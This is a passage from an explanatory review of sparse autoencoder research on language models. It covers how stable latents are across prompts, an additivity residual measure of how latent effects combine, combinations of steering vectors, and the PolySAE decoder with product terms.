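So the lost latents are good evidence that the set of latents active on a noun is not a fixed list of the object's properties, but weak evidence that the SAE has failed to find the network's features. A fairer test would start with latents that fire on shovels in many kinds of sentence, and check whether they still fire when the shovel is described as yellow. It would also measure how many latents disappear after a change unrelated to the object, such as replacing "This is" with "Here is".

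Bolik and colleagues compared how well a language model could explain lost latents, surviving latents and randomly chosen ones. The lost latents tended to score slightly lower, but the groups overlapped too much to tell what kind of information was missing.

They also compared active sets with human judgments about categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but such typicality ratings were almost unrelated to how much a word's active set overlapped with that of its category. Grouping words by shared latents recovered human categories about as well as the raw activations did in the larger Gemma models, but less well in GPT-2 and Llama. The raw activations also matched the typicality ratings poorly, so the problem may be the comparison with people rather than the SAEs.

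### Measuring whether effects add up

The active set can change between prompts even if latents have predictable effects within each one. Ma and colleagues studied the effects within a prompt. They selected the 16 latents with the largest values at one layer and token, and removed the contributions of random subsets. If $S$ is the set of latents they kept, the edited activation is

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i w_i,$$

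where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $w_i$ is its dictionary column. The rest of the activation stayed the same, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

The network then ran as usual from $h(S)$, and the researchers recorded a number $g(S)$ from its output, such as how strongly it preferred the correct form of a verb. They did this for 384 random subsets per prompt. They used 256 of them to fit an additive model,

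$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i,$$

and the other 128 to test it. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variance in the output that the best additive model leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(g(S))}.$$

It is 0 if the effects add exactly and 1 if the additive model explains nothing. The table shows how it works for two latents when all four subsets are equally likely.

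| How the latents combine | Output with neither | First only | Second only | Both | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| They reinforce each other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Exactly one is necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A small residual doesn't mean that interactions are negligible. When the latents reinforce each other, the best additive model predicts −0.25, 2.25, 1.25 and 3.75. Each prediction is wrong by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. Dividing this by the variance of the four outputs, 2.1875, gives a residual of about 3 per cent, even though the joint effect is a third larger than the sum of the separate effects. Even when neither latent has any effect without the other, an additive model explains two thirds of the variance.

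### Nearly additive within one prompt

Ma and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, including subject–verb agreement, recalling facts and the sentences about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. The median residual was between 0.015 and 0.082 in all 18 combinations of language model and task, so the additive model usually explained well over 90 per cent of the variance.

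These figures come from fairly late layers, where less computation remains that could make latents interact. At the earliest layers tested for three of the tasks, the residual was between 0.11 and 0.28. The residual was lower at the late layer in eight of nine comparisons between early and late layers. If the remaining computation were exactly linear, any way of dividing up the activation would give a residual of zero.

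To test whether the SAE's own latents matter, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same total. If the columns of $D$ are the original contributions, the mixtures are the columns of $DQ$, where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix whose rows each add up to 1. The median residual was lower for the SAE's latents in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.022, compared with 0.120 for the mixtures. But the difference was sometimes tiny. When Mistral compared numbers, the values were 0.065 and 0.066.

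This shows that the SAE's latents are better units for prediction than random mixtures of them, but not that they are parts. If a single latent accounts for almost the entire effect on the output, the output has only two values, depending on whether that latent is present, and an additive model can match any two values exactly. Mixing the contributions spreads the effect over all 16, so the output takes many intermediate values and any non-linearity in the later layers becomes visible. A latent for "red square" could have this advantage as easily as separate latents for "red" and "square".

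### What pairs of latents add

Ma and colleagues next added a term for each of the 120 pairs of latents, which counts only when both latents are present. They measured rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of held-out subsets by output. It rose in all 18 combinations of model and task, from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. Adding 120 random three-way terms instead typically made the ordering errors larger than the additive model's, so the improvement was not just due to more parameters.

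A better ranking helps in choosing the most effective subset. On average, the additive model's choice fell short of the best held-out subset by 2.7 per cent of the range of outputs, compared with 0.5 per cent for the model that included pairs. The additive model would have been good enough for many purposes.

Across six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, reconstruction error had almost no relation to how often the additive model got the direction of a change wrong, so good reconstruction did not guarantee predictable effects. The additivity residual was more closely related to these mistakes, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43, but some correlation is expected because the residual and the mistakes come from the same predictions.

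The effects were much less additive when the researchers added directions to the model's activations. They applied 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed layer and strength. They recorded the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects.

| Steering result | Additive model | Model with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained share of variance | 0.642 | 0.389 |
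| Rank fidelity, all subjects | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Rank fidelity, chemistry | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Rank fidelity, law | 0.506 | 0.416 |

Including pairs improved the overall ranking but made it worse in four of the 14 subjects. With only 100 questions per subject and 120 extra terms to estimate, the larger model may have fitted chance patterns in the sampled combinations.

Several differences could account for the weaker additivity. The steering vectors act at 16 different layers, so a change at one layer alters what later vectors are added to. They also add content that the prompt did not require, whereas the earlier experiment removed contributions that were already present. Finally, each answer is scored as either right or wrong. If an answer changes only when two vectors are applied together, their combined effect on accuracy will not be additive even if their effects on the model's preferences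 are. Repeating the experiment and measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy would show how much this matters.

### A decoder that multiplies latents

An ordinary SAE's decoder is additive, so interactions that arise in later layers cannot appear in it. Interactions inside the activation itself are a different matter, and *PolySAE* adds products of latents to the decoder to represent them:

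$$\hat h = b_d + \sum_i z_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, c_{ijk}.$$

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE. The vector $b_{ij}$ contributes only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, much like the extra vector $u$ that "nest egg" would need in addition to the vectors for "nest" and "egg". The last sum does the same for sets of three latents.

With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE instead compresses the latents into a short list of numbers, squares each one, and multiplies the results by a matrix to get a vector of the right length. Squaring produces the products automatically because, for two latents,

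$$(u_1z_1 + u_2z_2)^2 = u_1^2z_1^2 + 2u_1u_2\,z_1z_2 + u_2^2z_2^2.$$

For GPT-2 small, the list has 64 numbers, so all the pairs share 64 directions. The extra terms add about 3 per cent more parameters. They include the square of each latent, which lets a latent's contribution change direction as it becomes stronger, even if no other latent is involved.

The main example is the word "Starbucks" in a passage about beer and espresso. PolySAE had active latents for "star" and "coffee", with a strong interaction between them, while the ordinary SAE had a latent that also responds to Apple and Google. The paper argues that an additive decoder can't distinguish the company from a text that happens to mention stars and coffee. An additive decoder could distinguish them with a dedicated latent for Starbucks, but that latent would not show how the word relates to its parts. It is also debatable whether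 "star" and "coffee" are better parts than "company" for a network that has probably seen the name many times.

### Better probes, but not better reconstruction

*PolySAE* compares SAEs with and without the product terms on four language models and three SAE designs. When a classifier could use only one latent, the product terms raised the average F1 score by about eight percentage points. The table gives the results for TopK SAEs. The scores for five latents were calculated by adding the reported improvement to the score for one latent.

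| Model | Error, ordinary | Error, PolySAE | F1 with one latent, ordinary | F1 with one latent, PolySAE | F1 with five latents, ordinary | F1 with five latents, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

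With five latents, PolySAE's advantage shrinks on three of the models, and on Gemma the ordinary SAE is seven points ahead. PolySAE still leads on all four models with the other two SAE designs. The product terms therefore seem to change, often for the better, which information the encoder concentrates in a single latent.

This does not establish that the activations contain products of features. If they did, PolySAE should reconstruct them more accurately, because it can match an ordinary decoder by setting the extra terms to zero. But its error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The increases were small and had little effect on the language model's predictions, so PolySAE is still not a poor autoencoder. But the results suggest that probes benefit more from how the extra terms affect training than from a better description of the activations.

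The paper offers more direct evidence from the interactions themselves. The size of $b_{ij}$ had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often latents $i$ and $j$ were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. The paper concludes that the interactions capture more than co-occurrence, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. Covariance is calculated from the latents' activations, so it should depend on co-occurrence, while $b_{ij}$ is calculated from the decoder's weights alone.

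A language model then rated 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched the concept expected from its two latents. About 12 per cent scored above 0.9. Ratings for randomly matched pairs would show how many such scores to expect by chance.

### Steering towards a combination

*PolySAE* also reports a steering experiment with 27 compound concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline, which the researchers associated with the latents for "Canada" and "oil". They added the two latents' dictionary columns to GPT-2's activations, which made the concept's name a more likely next word than it was without steering in 230 of 324 cases. PolySAE's directions did better than an ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. The researchers drew these concepts from examples of interactions that PolySAE had learned, which may have given it an advantage.

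More importantly, the steering vector was $w_i + w_j$, the sum of the two columns, without the interaction vector $b_{ij}$. The experiment is therefore evidence that adding two of PolySAE's directions can lead the model to a compound concept, but it doesn't test whether the product terms have this effect. A more informative test would remove $b_{ij}$ from PolySAE's reconstruction for a text about Starbucks, feed the result to the language model, and see whether the model still treats the word as the name of a company.

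### Fixed prompts and changing prompts

The lost latents and the small additivity residuals are compatible because they concern different changes. Ma and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and removed some of its active latents. Bolik and colleagues changed the prompt, so the network computed a new activation and the SAE produced a new set of active latents. Suppose 16 latents are active on "shovel" and their effects add up perfectly. On "yellow shovel", five of them could still be replaced by five others whose effects also add up perfectly.

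Ma and colleagues also fit a new additive model to each prompt. The same latent could strongly favour one answer in one prompt and have no effect in another, and both models could still have residuals near zero. So a low residual means that measurements on a prompt can predict the effect of removing several latents on that prompt, but not necessarily on others.

The two studies also chose latents differently. Ma and colleagues used the 16 largest, while Bolik and colleagues counted every active latent. If adjectives mainly remove weak latents, the strongest ones could be fairly stable.

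One experiment could address both points. It would measure the effects of the 16 strongest latents on "This is a shovel", add "yellow", and count how many of the 16 are still active on the noun. It would then compare the remaining latents' effects on the same output before and after the change. If most remain active and have similar effects, the main latents behave like reusable parts even though the full active set is unstable. If they remain active but their effects change, knowing which latents are active is not enough to predict their effects.
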